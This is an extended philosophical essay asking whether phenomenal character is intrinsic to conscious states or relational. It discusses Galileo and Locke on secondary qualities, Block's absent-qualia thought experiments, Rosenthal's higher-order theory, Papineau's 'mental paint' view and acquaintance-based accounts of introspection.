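# Is phenomenal character intrinsic to conscious states, or a matter of their relations to other mental states?

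## Phenomenal character and where it might be located

Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to be in a mental state. A toothache hurts, and seeing a ripe tomato is a different experience from seeing a lime. Philosophers call such states phenomenally conscious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes them as states with a "feel".

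Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its phenomenal character. Some hold that the character belongs to the state itself, so that hurting is a property of a toothache in the way that roundness is a property of a tomato. Others hold that it depends on how the state relates to other things in the same mind. On one such view, a toothache hurts because a further mental state makes the subject aware of it. On another, the character depends on the other sensory qualities the subject can have. For example, the red we experience when we see a tomato is the quality it is because it is close to orange and far from green.

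### Which quality, and whether it is like anything

The phrase "phenomenal character" can conflate two facts. When a person looks at a tomato, the visual state has a particular quality, that of seeing red rather than green. There is also something it is like for the person to be in that state. Likewise, a toothache is an ache rather than an itch, and the person feels it. Sensory quality is the property by which sensory states of one kind differ from each other. This definition leaves open whether a state can have such a quality unconsciously. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who defends relational accounts of both facts, calls sensory quality "mental quality".

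Part of the dispute is whether these are two facts. According to Rosenthal's *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023), the most widely accepted view today is that consciousness is built into sensory quality, so no quality can occur without it. Some who hold this view treat the qualities as types of consciousness. A sensation of red and a pain would be ways of being conscious, just as scarlet and crimson are ways of being red. Rosenthal thinks that a state's quality and its being conscious are separate properties, and that the first can occur without the second. A visual state could then have the quality red, and help someone pick out tomatoes, without there being anything it is like to be in that state.

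People who readily accept unconscious thoughts are often reluctant to accept unconscious feelings. Rosenthal points out that Freud held that the mental is in itself unconscious, yet denied that feelings could be unconscious. An unfelt toothache seems contradictory to many people, while an unnoticed perception of a tomato does not, so the two examples need separate treatment.

One can separate quality from awareness without sharing Rosenthal's theory. Rosenberg (2023), in *First-Order Representationalist Panqualityism*, distinguishes qualities, the properties we are aware of in experience, from phenomenal properties, the properties of being aware of those qualities. Panqualityism holds that the qualities are fundamental and the awareness is not, so a panqualityist can refuse to analyse red in other terms and still need to analyse what it is to be aware of red. Whether phenomenal character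 is intrinsic is therefore two questions, and a philosopher may hold that the quality is intrinsic but that its being like something to have it is not.

### What "intrinsic" means

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever else exists. Mass is the usual example. Weight is extrinsic because it depends on the pull of other bodies, and being an uncle is extrinsic too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses a test from the philosopher David Lewis to tell the two apart: if a thing has an intrinsic property, so does any perfect duplicate of it, whereas duplicates in different surroundings differ in their extrinsic properties.

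This gives a test for mental states. We can imagine an exact duplicate of the toothache with everything else removed, including the decayed tooth, any thoughts about the pain and any memory of other pains. If the duplicate would still hurt, then hurting is intrinsic to the toothache. Otherwise, the hurting depended on something that was removed.

The removal test wrongly counts as intrinsic a few properties that amount to the absence of other things. For example, a thing alone in its world has the property of not being within a mile of a tree, which is plainly not intrinsic. To exclude such properties, we can ask whether a duplicate of the thing would have the property whatever its surroundings.

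The word "intrinsic" is also used for three other ideas. One is being essential. A tomato's roundness is intrinsic but not essential, since the tomato could be squashed and still be the same tomato. Conversely, many philosophers think that a person could not have had different parents, which would make an extrinsic property essential. J. Michael Dunn, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows here, regards it as a misuse to treat the two words as equivalent. The difference matters for pain. Suppose that nothing counts as a pain unless its subject is aware of it. Awareness would then be essential to pain, but it could still be a separate state, in which case the pain's being felt would be a relation between the two. Writers who describe consciousness as "built in" to sensory quality, "essential" to it or "intrinsic" to it are therefore not all making the same claim.

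An intrinsic property can be complex. Most people have the property of having longer legs than arms, which depends on how their own parts compare. A toothache may throb with a rhythm and a rising intensity, and a duplicate would throb in the same way. Because a thing's parts can stand in relations, "relational" is not the exact opposite of "intrinsic". In the sense that matters for phenomenal character, a relational analysis is one on which having a property consists in standing in relations to *other* things.

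Finally, a property can be intrinsic even if something outside the thing caused it. The philosopher Brian Ellis distinguished the properties a thing has independently of outside forces from those it has because of them. The shape of a stretched rubber band belongs to the second group, since it depends on the hands pulling the band. Yet if shape is intrinsic at all, the stretched band has its shape intrinsically. Similarly, bacteria may cause a toothache and sunlight may cause the sight of a tomato without making the character of either state extrinsic.

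Whether a property counts as intrinsic also depends on what is taken to have it. A stone is a keystone only because other stones lean on it, so being a keystone is extrinsic to the stone, though having a keystone is intrinsic to the arch. Suppose that a toothache hurts only because its owner is aware of it. Hurting is then extrinsic to the toothache, because a duplicate of the toothache without the awareness would not hurt. But a duplicate of the whole person would have both the toothache and the awareness of it, and so would be in pain. Being in pain would therefore be intrinsic to the person. Someone who rejects the intrinsic view of conscious states can thus agree that whether a person is in pain depends on nothing outside that person. A theorist who draws the boundary of the toothache to include the awareness can accept the same facts and call the hurting intrinsic to the state.

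### How colours came to be in the mind

People ordinarily think of a tomato's red as being on its skin, though they don't locate the pain of a toothache in the sugar that rotted the tooth. The idea that colour, like pain, belongs to the perceiver became prominent with the new physics of the seventeenth century.

In *The Assayer* (1623), a polemic about comets, Galileo asked what heat is. He found that he could not conceive of a body without giving it a shape, a size, a place, a number, and motion or rest, but he could conceive of one without making it red or white, bitter or sweet. He concluded that tastes, odours and colours are mere names so far as the object is concerned. He compared them to a tickle. A hand moves and touches in the same way whether it passes over a marble statue or a living man, but the man, touched under the armpit, feels a tickle. Galileo thought it would be a serious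 error to credit the hand with a special power of "tickling" besides moving and touching, and that a feather drawn under the nose has no such property either. In his view, colours and tastes are no more in objects than the tickle is in the feather. Fire, on this account, is a swarm of minute particles with certain shapes and speeds, and heat is what we feel when they enter us.

Galileo's argument from what one can conceive is the weaker part of his case. It shows at most that the bare idea of a body does not include colour, and bodies may have properties that this idea leaves out. Most of the persuasive force comes from the example of the tickle, but a tickle never seems to be in the feather, while red does seem to be on the tomato. Galileo was more guarded about sight than about the other senses and admitted that he understood very little of it.

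English translations differ on where Galileo located sensory qualities. Stillman Drake's translation places them in "the consciousness". The translation McGinn quotes in *Heat, Color, Shape, and Taste* places them "only in the sensitive body", meaning the living animal, which leaves open whether they are conscious or even mental.

John Locke gave the doctrine its standard form later in the century, in a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls the most influential and heavily discussed treatment of the distinction in the history of philosophy. Primary qualities such as shape and motion are in bodies much as they appear to us. Secondary qualities such as colour are only powers that bodies have, through their primary qualities, to produce sensations in us. So the tomato has a power, but the red that we experience is in the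 mind. Locke too used the comparison with pain. A fire warms us at one distance and hurts us at a shorter one, and he saw no reason to place the warmth in the fire if the pain is only in us.

In the twentieth century Wilfrid Sellars restated the problem as a clash between two pictures of the world. In the "manifest image", the refined version of common sense, objects have the colours we see them to have. In the "scientific image", they are systems of imperceptible particles with no such colours. Sellars used the example of a pink ice cube, which looks pink through and through, down to its smallest visible region. A ladder can consist of parts that are not ladders, because being a ladder depends on how rungs and rails fit together, but it seems that no arrangement of colourless particles could make the cube pink in this way. Coates (2017) explains in *Perception Naturalised* that Sellars's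 solution was to reinterpret the pink as a feature of the inner state that the cube normally causes in the perceiver.

The case for inner states of this kind also rests on perceptual error. deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, gives the example of someone who seems to see a red ball when there is no ball. Sellars explains the appearance by positing sense impressions, internal states that a red ball would normally produce but that here occur without one. It would be odd if such states occurred only when perception went wrong, so they must also occur when it goes right. They need not block the perceiver's view of the world. deVries compares them to a window, which is a link in the causal chain between the viewer and the garden but which the viewer still sees through. Sellars held that in both cases something in some way pink or red is present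 to the perceiver "other than as thought of". This formula does not explain how it can be present or what exactly has the colour.

The inference is contestable because, as Coates notes, Sellars assumes that experiences which seem alike to their subject have a common nature. Naive realists deny this. They hold that to see a tomato is to stand in a direct relation to it, and that a hallucination is a different kind of state which the subject merely cannot tell apart from seeing. If they are right, the red can still be a property of the tomato.

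Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, objects to the relocation on other grounds. We ordinarily suppose that tomatoes are red in the dark, where their colour appears to nobody. He concludes that we do not think of physical colour in terms of how it appears, and that nothing prevents physics from describing it. In his view, only someone who has already defined red by its conscious appearance will find no room for it in the physical world and move it into the mind, still defined that way. Coates had answered an earlier version of this objection. He replies that, in the manifest image, the unseen tomato has the same red that we see when we look at it, and that physics leaves this colour out.

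The reply is plausible as a reading of common sense. But both philosophers accept that perceivers have inner states with sensory qualities, and they disagree about what one may assume about them at the start. If red had to move into the mind as the colour we consciously see, consciousness will seem to be part of the mental quality. If the move was unnecessary, one can first identify that quality as the property that enables a person to pick out red things in perception, and then ask separately what makes it conscious.

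### The candidate locations

Philosophers have placed the phenomenal character of seeing a tomato in at least five places.

Phenomenal character might be located in the perceived object. For the naive realist, the red a person is aware of when looking at a tomato is the tomato's own colour. Coates objects that the naive realist must say which object a person is seeing, and that only the causal chain from object to experience settles this, though a direct relation to the object was supposed to make that chain unnecessary. The proposal also fits toothache badly, because the only available object is the damaged tooth, and a tooth can be badly damaged without hurting.

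Phenomenal character may instead belong to the first-order state, the mental state about the world or the body, such as the perception of the tomato or the ache. The intrinsic view most naturally locates it there. On that view, a duplicate of the ache would hurt whatever else its owner thought or felt.

A more surprising proposal is that phenomenal character is a property of higher-order awareness, a mental state that represents its subject as being in some first-order state, such as having a toothache. If so, the toothache itself is at most a cause of this awareness or an occasion for it.

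Phenomenal character may also lie in the relation between the ache and the subject's awareness of it, in which case neither state would be enough alone. Theorists who hold this view usually start from the transitivity principle, according to which a mental state is conscious only if its subject is suitably aware of being in it. The ache is then conscious in the way a person is famous, by being the object of someone's attitude.

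Phenomenal character may instead lie only in how things are represented as being. For Rosenthal, what it is like to see red is the mental appearance of being in a state with that quality. On this proposal, the character depends on what the higher-order awareness represents, not on any colour or hurt in the awareness itself. There is also a first-order version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye. On their view, a conscious perception of red is a state that represents red in fine detail and is available to guide thought and action. Someone who hallucinates a red tomato represents red, although nothing in front of them or in their head need be red.

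Relations and representations are easy to confuse because representing is often called a relation. A relation between two states requires both to exist, but a state can represent something that does not exist. A person could therefore in principle be represented as having a toothache when there is no toothache to be aware of.

Some of the five locations are compatible, because a state's sensory quality and the fact that there is something it is like to be in that state can be located in different places. Rosenthal locates the quality in the first-order state, where it plays its role in perception, and locates what it is like in the subject's awareness of being in that state.

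### Which relations are in question

A sensory state stands in many kinds of relations, but only some bear on whether its character is intrinsic. The dispute between intrinsic and relational accounts of conscious states concerns relations inside the subject, two of which matter. Naive realism and theories about how perceptions come to be about things deal with the state's relations to external objects, such as the tomato that caused it.

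The relation to a higher-order state is meant to explain why there is something it is like to have a toothache, while relations to other sensory qualities are meant to explain which quality a state has. Rosenthal contrasts an "atomic" description, which takes each quality on its own, with one that places each quality in a quality space, where qualities are ordered by similarity and difference. External objects have a secondary role in the quality-space analysis, as the stimuli experimenters use to find out which qualities a person can distinguish.

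A defender of intrinsic qualities can accept that red resembles orange more than it resembles green. Two coins can resemble each other in being copper, though each would be copper without the other. The disagreement is over the order of explanation. On the intrinsic view, red resembles orange because of what each of them is, whereas on the relational analysis, being red is nothing more than having a particular place among the other qualities.

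The two relational analyses are also independent. One can hold that red is the quality it is because of its place among the colours, and that every sensation of red is conscious by its own nature. One can also hold that red is the quality it is in itself, and that a sensation of red becomes conscious only when the subject is aware of it. An argument against higher-order awareness therefore does not refute the quality-space analysis, and an argument that structure cannot fix a quality does not show that the quality is always conscious.

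## The argument from sensory quality for intrinsic character

Ned Block and David Papineau hold that phenomenal character is intrinsic to the conscious state. This view does not require anything non-physical. Papineau is a physicalist, and Block is open to the idea that science will identify the qualities of experience with biological properties of the brain.

### Mental paint

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block explains phenomenal consciousness by synonyms and examples. It is experience, which we have when we see, hear, smell, taste or are in pain. He takes the experiential properties of a state to be distinct from its role in thinking and acting and from its being about something. He contrasts phenomenal consciousness with "access consciousness", which depends on what a representation does in the rest of the system. A representation is access-conscious when the mind broadcasts it for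 use in reasoning and in the rational control of action. Block thinks that if we picture the mind as a set of modules, a content becomes phenomenally conscious because of what happens inside one module, and access-conscious because of the flow of information between modules.

Block uses the phrase "mental paint", borrowed from Gilbert Harman, for qualities of perception that go beyond what a person is directly aware of and beyond what the experience represents. *Attention and Mental Paint* (Block 2010) argues for such qualities from the effects of attention. When people keep their eyes still and move their attention around a scene, the apparent size, contrast or colour saturation of an object can change. Block argues that neither the attended nor the unattended appearance need be an illusion. He compares this with loudness. Two sounds of the same physical intensity can differ in loudness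 because they differ in frequency, bandwidth or duration, and neither misleads the listener. If the object has not changed and both appearances are accurate, the difference seems to lie in the experience.

Block directs this argument at naive realists and at philosophers who explain phenomenal character by what a perception represents. It does not count against Rosenthal's view, because he also accepts that perceptions have mental qualities.

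Papineau goes further than Block. Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, holds that sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, not essentially related to any further object or property. Block thinks that an experience of colour or shape has paint in addition to its relational aspects, whereas Papineau thinks "it's all paint". He accepts that experiences represent the world, but only in the way that the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris" does. The same marks could have meant something else, or nothing. Likewise, the experience that tomatoes now cause in us represents tomatoes because of what usually causes it and what behaviour it guides. With other causes, it would have felt the same but represented something different. Block allows that some of what an experience represents may be intrinsic to its phenomenal character.

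Papineau argues that someone who hallucinates a tomato is in a concrete state, with causes and effects at a particular time. Many representationalists say that the character of this state consists in a relation to the property red, although nothing present is red. Papineau thinks that a relation to an abstract property cannot make up a concrete state. He also observes that similarities between sensory states seem to go with similarities in the brain rather than in the objects perceived. He accepts that colours and shapes cohere in stable, object-like clusters, but he regards this as structure within experience.

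Papineau describes these states as intrinsic to *people*. This excludes the tomato from the experience but not higher-order awareness, since a toothache together with the awareness of it is also a state of a person. To exclude that awareness, an intrinsic theorist needs an argument about the sensory states themselves.

### The argument in steps

Such an argument runs as follows.

1. The redness of an experience seems to be a simple feature present in it. (Intuition.)
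2. A description of the experience's relations to other things seems to leave out what the redness is. (Intuition.)
3. All the experience's causal and functional relations could hold with the redness absent. (Intuitions about imagined cases, with some supporting argument.)
4. Being the object of a thought could not give the experience a quality that it lacked. (Intuition, with some supporting argument.)
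5. Therefore, the redness belongs to the experience in itself.

The apparent presence of redness in an experience is weak evidence that the experience's character is intrinsic. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, quotes Rosenthal's remark that a visual experience of a tomato is not red in the way the tomato is. Rosenthal concludes that the experience has some other property, a mental quality, but Byrne denies that there are mental qualities in Rosenthal's sense. If Byrne is right, the simple feature that seems to be present may just be the tomato's colour. A feature can also seem simple without being simple. The flavour of a strawberry seems to be a single quality, though it depends on smell as well as taste.

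Frank Jackson's story of Mary lends support to the idea that relational descriptions leave something out. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white environment, and when she first sees red she seems to learn something. Block, in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, accepts that she does, but denies that she learns a new fact. He compares her to someone who knows that Lake Michigan is filled with H2O and then learns that it is filled with water. In his view, Mary gains a new concept of a state she could already describe scientifically.

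Block's answer defends physicalism but somewhat weakens the argument for intrinsic qualities. A description of Mary's neurons also seems to leave out what red is like, yet on Block's account it may still pick out the very state she is in. A relational theorist can say the same about a description of that state's relations. A physicalist who holds that phenomenal character is intrinsic therefore needs some further reason to think the apparent omission counts against the relational view but not against physicalism.

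### Imagined minds without qualities

Philosophers often call the felt qualities of experience "qualia". Block (1995), in *Qualia*, notes that hardly anyone would deny that qualia in this sense exist. Philosophers disagree over whether we can characterise them by what states represent or do. In his best-known case against doing so, Block attacks functionalism, the theory that a mental state's causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states make it the state it is.

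Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, explains the theory with a toy example. Suppose that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. A functionalist definition replaces the words "pain" and "worry" with variables and keeps the pattern. If T is a complete psychological theory, the I's are inputs, the O's are outputs and F₁₇ is the variable that replaced "pain", the definition is:

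x is in pain ⇔ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ, I₁ … Iₖ, O₁ … Oₘ) and x has F₁₇]

In the toy theory, being in pain is being in a state that is caused by skin damage and that causes both the cry and a further state, which wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine that met this definition but felt nothing, using artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch". Functionalists hypothesize that some much richer theory would leave nothing out, and Block's other cases are meant to test that hypothesis.

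Block's homunculi-head is an imagined body that looks like yours. Inside its head, the nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, and buttons operate the nerves to the muscles. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and each of a group of little men follows one rule. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. If the rules together match the ones that describe you, the system is functionally equivalent to you. Block thinks we have reason to doubt whether there is anything it is like to be this system.

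**The population of China.** Block next replaces the little men with a billion people, who communicate by radio and read the state card displayed on satellites. The system would need to run for only an hour to have the required functional organisation, because that organisation includes what the system would have done with other inputs. It would be very slow, but Block sees no reason why speed should matter to having a mind.

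Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that an adequate simulation of a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 homunculi, more than we can imagine. Block can reply that the case only needs to be possible, not practicable. But then the crowd we picture is far too small to simulate a mind, and our intuition about it may not apply to a crowd that could. A more manageable design would have each person imitate a single neuron, but Block concedes in a note that intuition seems to fail for that version.

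Suppose that X-rays revealed thousands of trained fleas in your own head, carrying out the rules. You might insist that you would still have experiences, so at least one such system would have them. Block replies that this assumes what he doubts, and compares it to asking someone who doubts that God exists what he would say if he turned out to be God. The reply is fair, but it also shows that Block starts only from a doubt that such a system feels anything, which does not establish that it could feel nothing.

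Hilary Putnam had tried to exclude systems like the homunculi-head by stipulating that nothing that feels pain has parts that are themselves organised like a pain-feeling creature. Block answers with the case of the elementary-particle people, tiny people in another region of the universe who fly spaceships that imitate our electrons and protons. You settle there, and after some years of eating and breathing, your body consists mainly of these ships. The chemistry of your synapses works as before, and Block thinks that you would still feel pain. So the presence of little people does not explain our doubts about the homunculi-head. Block suggests that our intuitions reflect a reasonable belief that our mental states depend on our particular psychology or neurophysiology.

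This diagnosis gives some support to Rosenthal's view that intuitions are theoretical claims in disguise. As evidence, he notes that we can predict people's intuitions about a topic from their theories, and their theories from their intuitions. Someone who does not already believe that the biological details matter may not share Block's doubts.

In this version, your psychological duplicate is a system in which little men carry out the basic operations of scientific psychology. One produces items from a list, for example, and another compares them with other representations. Every psychological theory that is true of you is also true of this system. Block accepts that it remembers and believes things but doubts that it has qualia. Experiments that relate the amplitude of sound waves to the intensity of the sensation would give the same results for the duplicate as for you, even if it felt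 nothing. Block infers that qualia may not be in the domain of psychology.

The obvious objection is that the duplicate would believe it had a headache when you did, and that nobody can be wrong about having a headache. Block thinks people can be wrong about this, and adds that if they can't, the duplicate doesn't really have the belief, and functionalism is false of beliefs as well.

Some functionalists might specify inputs and outputs only as inputs and outputs, without saying what they are. Against this view, Block imagines a rich sheikh who manipulates Bolivia's finances until the economy's states are related to one another as his own mental states are. Block treats it as settled that the economy could not have mental states. This case produces the firmest intuition of all the cases, but it affects the fewest theories. It is a problem for anyone who thinks a pattern of relations is enough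 for a mind, whatever stands in those relations.

Block supports his intuition with argument. He admits that a lump of grey matter seems no more likely to have experiences than a crowd of little men, but we know that we have both brains and experiences. The homunculi-head's screams give us no similar reason to think it feels pain, because its makers designed it to imitate our screams. On the burden of proof, Block holds that we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we can't explain the absurdity away and have no good reason to believe the doctrine. So the force of the cases depends partly on how good the arguments for functionalism are.

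Shoemaker rejects Block's conclusion outright in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. *Debating Functionalism (Block, Chalmers) (Part One)*, by Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues, summarises a different reply that David Chalmers made in 1995. If a functional duplicate of you could lack experience, there could also be creatures halfway between you and it, and Chalmers thinks we can give no satisfactory account of what their experiences would be like. Even if he is right, he may have shown only that qualities always accompany a certain organisation, not that they consist in it.

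### Whether a thought could supply the quality

Block also argues that being thought about cannot give a state its phenomenal character. He describes the higher-order theory as having three ingredients: a representation of red, a thought, and the thought's being about the representation. He asks why the three together should amount to a conscious experience of red when each can occur without consciousness. Neuroscientists might explain all three, he argues, but they have no reason to expect a "magic glow" when the three combine. He imagines a rival theory on which thoughts about thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of levels is prime. We would want to know what is special about prime numbers, but that puzzle would arise only because of the theory.

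Block also imagines someone who learns through biofeedback to know the state of their liver without inference. The liver does not become conscious as a result. Rosenthal stipulates that only mental states can become conscious in this way, and Block objects that such stipulations are ad hoc in a theory meant to explain what consciousness is.

The claim about thought is ambiguous, however. If "quality" means sensory quality, Rosenthal agrees with it. If it means that there is something it is like to be in the state, he denies that the thought adds anything to the perception, since it only makes the subject aware of the perception. Block's argument will persuade those who already think that consciousness must be a further feature of the perception. His example of the liver is more damaging, because Rosenthal still has to explain why awareness makes mental states conscious but not states of the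 liver.

### Does the intrinsic view create the explanatory gap?

Block's complaint about the missing glow draws on the explanatory gap. Nothing we know explains why the neural basis of an experience of green is the basis of that experience rather than of a different one or none. Block thinks a theory of consciousness should acknowledge this gap, and he objects that the higher-order theory does not.

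Rosenthal replies that the intrinsic view creates the explanatory gap. If consciousness is built into sensory quality, he argues, then how a quality appears in consciousness settles what it is. But on this view, consciousness reveals no connection between a quality and anything else, such as the stimuli that cause it or the behaviour it leads to. The intrinsic theorist cannot even identify red as the quality that ripe tomatoes produce, if tomatoes might undetectably produce different qualities in different people. That leaves us with nothing informative to say about any quality, so we can't explain how qualities arise from the brain.

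Rosenthal thinks Block concedes this in his own writings. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness "in any remotely non-circular way". Asked what qualia are, he answered, half in jest, with Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz that anyone who has to ask will never know.

The difficulty of describing phenomenal character is no evidence that it is relational. Block is not embarrassed by the lack of a definition, since the history of philosophy gives little reason to expect a reductive definition of anything. We can also say a great deal about things we cannot define. Block says, for example, that hearing a sound from the left differs from hearing it from the right, and that loudness varies with a sound's duration. These informative statements about phenomenal character mention relations, but so do most informative statements about mass, an intrinsic property that physicists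 describe by how massive bodies behave.

Rosenthal also assumes that, if quality is intrinsically conscious, only the subject's own consciousness can reveal what it is. Papineau can reject this assumption, because if experiences are brain states, other people can investigate them. Rosenthal could answer that scientists discover which brain states matter by testing which stimuli people can tell apart, and so rely on the role of qualities in perception. But that role could be our evidence for a quality without being the quality itself.

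The charge that the intrinsic view creates the gap is too strong for another reason. Block points out that the puzzle arises without any special theory of consciousness, as soon as we accept that experience has a basis in the brain and ask why this basis goes with this experience. T. H. Huxley wrote in 1866 that consciousness arising from irritated nervous tissue was as unaccountable as the Djin appearing when Aladdin rubbed his lamp.

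An intrinsic theorist can also explain the gap by appeal to the concepts we use. Papineau notes that our everyday concept of water picks it out by its causal role. Given all the physical truths, we could work out that H2O plays that role and so deduce the truths about water. If our concepts of experiences do not invoke causal roles, we cannot make such a deduction about experiences, even if they are physical. Block agrees that the gap lies between concepts rather than between two kinds of property, but doubts that this removes it. A person can think of orange both as "the colour I am now experiencing" and as "the colour between red and yellow" without any mystery arising. He compares our position to that of a pre-Socratic philosopher, who could not have understood how heat could be motion because he lacked the concept of kinetic energy.

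Rosenthal is partly right. He uses perception to explain why a state has one quality rather than another, and awareness to explain why it is conscious. The intrinsic view by itself explains neither, so its defenders must show that his explanations fail before they can treat the gap as evidence for their view.

### From insufficient relations to an intrinsic quality

Even if Block is right about every imagined mind, it does not follow that redness is intrinsic. His cases are meant to show that certain causal relations are not *sufficient* for a quality, but a quality is intrinsic only if relations to other things are also not *necessary* for it. Having once been married is not sufficient for being a widow, yet being a widow is still relational. Redness could likewise require both a certain kind of brain tissue and certain relations to other states.

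Block mentions some evidence that a quality can occur without its usual role. After frontal lobotomies, patients typically report that they still have pains but are no longer bothered by them. Block suggests that an ordinary pain may be a composite of a felt quality and a functional role. But these patients recognise pinpricks as sharp and tell their doctors about their pains, so they have lost only some of the usual relations and are still aware of the pain.

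Block's own account of the brain raises a further difficulty for the intrinsic view. Activity in MT+, an area of the visual cortex, is closely tied to the experience of motion, but Block points out that nobody thinks a section of visual cortex in a bottle would be conscious. He suggests that the activity may also have to generate feedback to lower visual areas, and that active connections between the cortex and the top of the brain stem may be needed. The activity in MT+ would not keep its phenomenal character if everything else were removed, so it does not have that character intrinsically. At most, a larger state that includes these connections does. An intrinsic theorist who includes the brain stem in the experience needs a reason to leave out the subject's awareness.

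## The argument from introspective access

A person with a toothache does not infer from evidence that it hurts. They also seem to notice only the hurting, and no second mental state directed at the ache. This may look like a reason to think that the hurting belongs to the ache alone, and that awareness of the ache is not part of what makes it hurt.

According to this argument, we know what an experience is like without inference, and how it appears to us also seems to be how it is. So when we attend to a toothache, we are aware of the hurting itself and not just a sign of it. We find no relation to another mental state in it, so the hurting does not consist in such a relation.

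### Appearance and reality

A tomato that looks grey at dusk may really be red, and we can find this out by turning on a light. In his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel doubted that anyone could make a similar discovery about an experience. He wrote that it seems senseless to look for a reality behind an experience that differs from how the experience appears, a remark Rosenthal specifically criticizes.

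Giustina (2023), in *Acquaintance and the Qualitative Character of Conscious Intentional States*, defends a version of this claim. If you brush against an iron that is off and feel burning heat, the sensation misleads you about the iron. Giustina holds that your awareness of the sensation cannot mislead you in the same way, because if you seem to be feeling burning heat, you are feeling it. She accepts that people can misjudge their experiences, as when someone carelessly takes a tickle for an itch. She also accepts that there may be more to an experience than appears to the subject, such as brain processes that are part of its fundamental nature.

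If an experience has aspects that do not appear to its subject, one of those aspects could be the experience's relation to another mental state.

Rosenthal can agree that what an experience is like is just how it appears, since he takes phenomenal character to be a mental appearance. He places the gap between this appearance and the sensory quality of the first-order state. Nagel's remark rules out that gap only if sensory quality and phenomenal character are the same, and Rosenthal thinks this assumption merely restates the intrinsic view.

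### Acquaintance

Our experiences may seem so close to us because our awareness of them contains them. Philosophers call this kind of awareness acquaintance, a term Bertrand Russell popularized in the early twentieth century. As Gertler (2012) explains in *Renewed Acquaintance*, Russell held that we are acquainted with whatever we are aware of directly, without relying on inference or knowledge of any truths. His test was whether we can doubt that the thing exists. You can doubt that the table in front of you exists, because your awareness of it depends on light travelling from the table to your eyes and causing a visual experience. For all you know, that experience has some other cause. Your awareness of a pain doesn't depend on an intermediary like this, so you can't doubt the pain in the same way.

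Gertler defends a narrower view, about introspective judgements. If you pinch yourself gently and attend to the feeling, you can judge that *this* quality is present in you now. In perception, the word "that" refers to its object through a causal chain. A guest at a party who speaks of "that man drinking a martini" refers to the man who caused the impression, even if his glass contains water. According to Gertler, the feeling of the pinch not only causes an impression but is part of how things seem to you. It therefore supplies part of the content of your judgement, which already contains what makes it true. She thinks that the justification of some judgements of this kind depends only on the subject's conscious states at the time, and that no empirical judgement without these features is as well justified.

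Eric Schwitzgebel objects to arguments of this sort because "appears" has two senses. How an experience appears can mean what it is like or what the subject is inclined to believe about it, and these can differ. A hen with 48 visible speckles may give you a slightly different experience from a hen with 47, though you cannot tell the two experiences apart. Gertler accepts the point but replies that belief and experience need to coincide only sometimes, as they do with the pinch. She draws a comparison with mathematics, where some judgements rest securely on pure reason although people often miscalculate.

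The reply succeeds because Gertler claims only that we have secure knowledge that a certain quality is present, and that we have a way of referring to it. Her theory leaves open what the quality consists in.

In *Inner Acquaintance Theories of Consciousness*, Giustina uses acquaintance to explain why some mental states are conscious at all. She accepts that a state is conscious because its subject is aware of it. Most philosophers who say this think the awareness is a representation, either by a separate state or by the conscious state itself. But a representation can lack an object, as a picture of a unicorn does. Giustina thinks the awareness is acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that does not exist, so on her theory nobody can be aware of an experience that is not there.

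She thinks we learn more by analysing acquaintance as a relation between two mental states than by leaving it as an unexplained relation between a person and an experience. When you see a rose, the rose causes your perception, and each could exist without the other. When you are aware of smelling a cake, the smell experience is part of your state of awareness. This explains why the awareness cannot occur without the experience, and why no causal process has to connect them.

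Giustina's theory preserves the closeness that makes acquaintance attractive, but it is still relational, since it holds that a smell is conscious because of its relation to the state of awareness that contains it. In her paper on qualitative character, Giustina holds that what a perception represents determines which quality it has, and that the subject's acquaintance with what it represents makes it like something to have the perception. A subliminal perception of a grey sky represents grey, but it is like nothing to have it, because its subject is not acquainted with what it represents. Sam Coleman, in *Natural Acquaintance*, also models acquaintance with a higher-order theory that does without representation, in which a higher-order thought displays a first-order state much as quotation marks display a word.

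An intrinsic theorist could again count the awareness as part of the experience. But the appeal to introspection was meant to leave the awareness out.

Giustina also argues that we are acquainted with the whole of our experience at a time, and with each part only through the whole. While her cake bakes, she smells vanilla, feels hungry, thinks about consciousness and is proud of her baking. She finds it implausible that she bears a separate relation of acquaintance to each of these. She is acquainted with the smell by being acquainted with the whole experience, just as one sees a tree's leaves by seeing the tree. If she is right, we are never acquainted with a quality by itself, and it is harder to claim that introspection shows us what the quality would be without the others.

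### Revelation, and what Mary learns

We can conclude that a quality involves no relation only if we know that no part of its nature escapes us. According to the thesis of revelation, none does, because having an experience reveals the nature of its quality. Russell came close to this thesis when he said that to be acquainted with a thing is to know it "perfectly and completely". Gertler takes no position on that claim.

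Revelation is a much stronger claim than acquaintance, as the case of Jackson's Mary shows. Mary learns all the physical facts before she first sees red. According to a defender of acquaintance, she can at first think of the experience of red only by description, as the state that ripe tomatoes cause in other people. Once she sees a tomato, she can attend to the quality and think of it as *this* one, with the quality itself as part of her thought, though she may still grasp very little of its nature.

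A defender of revelation says that Mary now knows what the quality is. Before she saw the tomato, she knew what causes experiences of red, what people do as a result, and how they compare red with orange and green. If the quality consisted in relations like these, she would already have known its nature. She learns its nature only by seeing red, so the quality must consist in something else.

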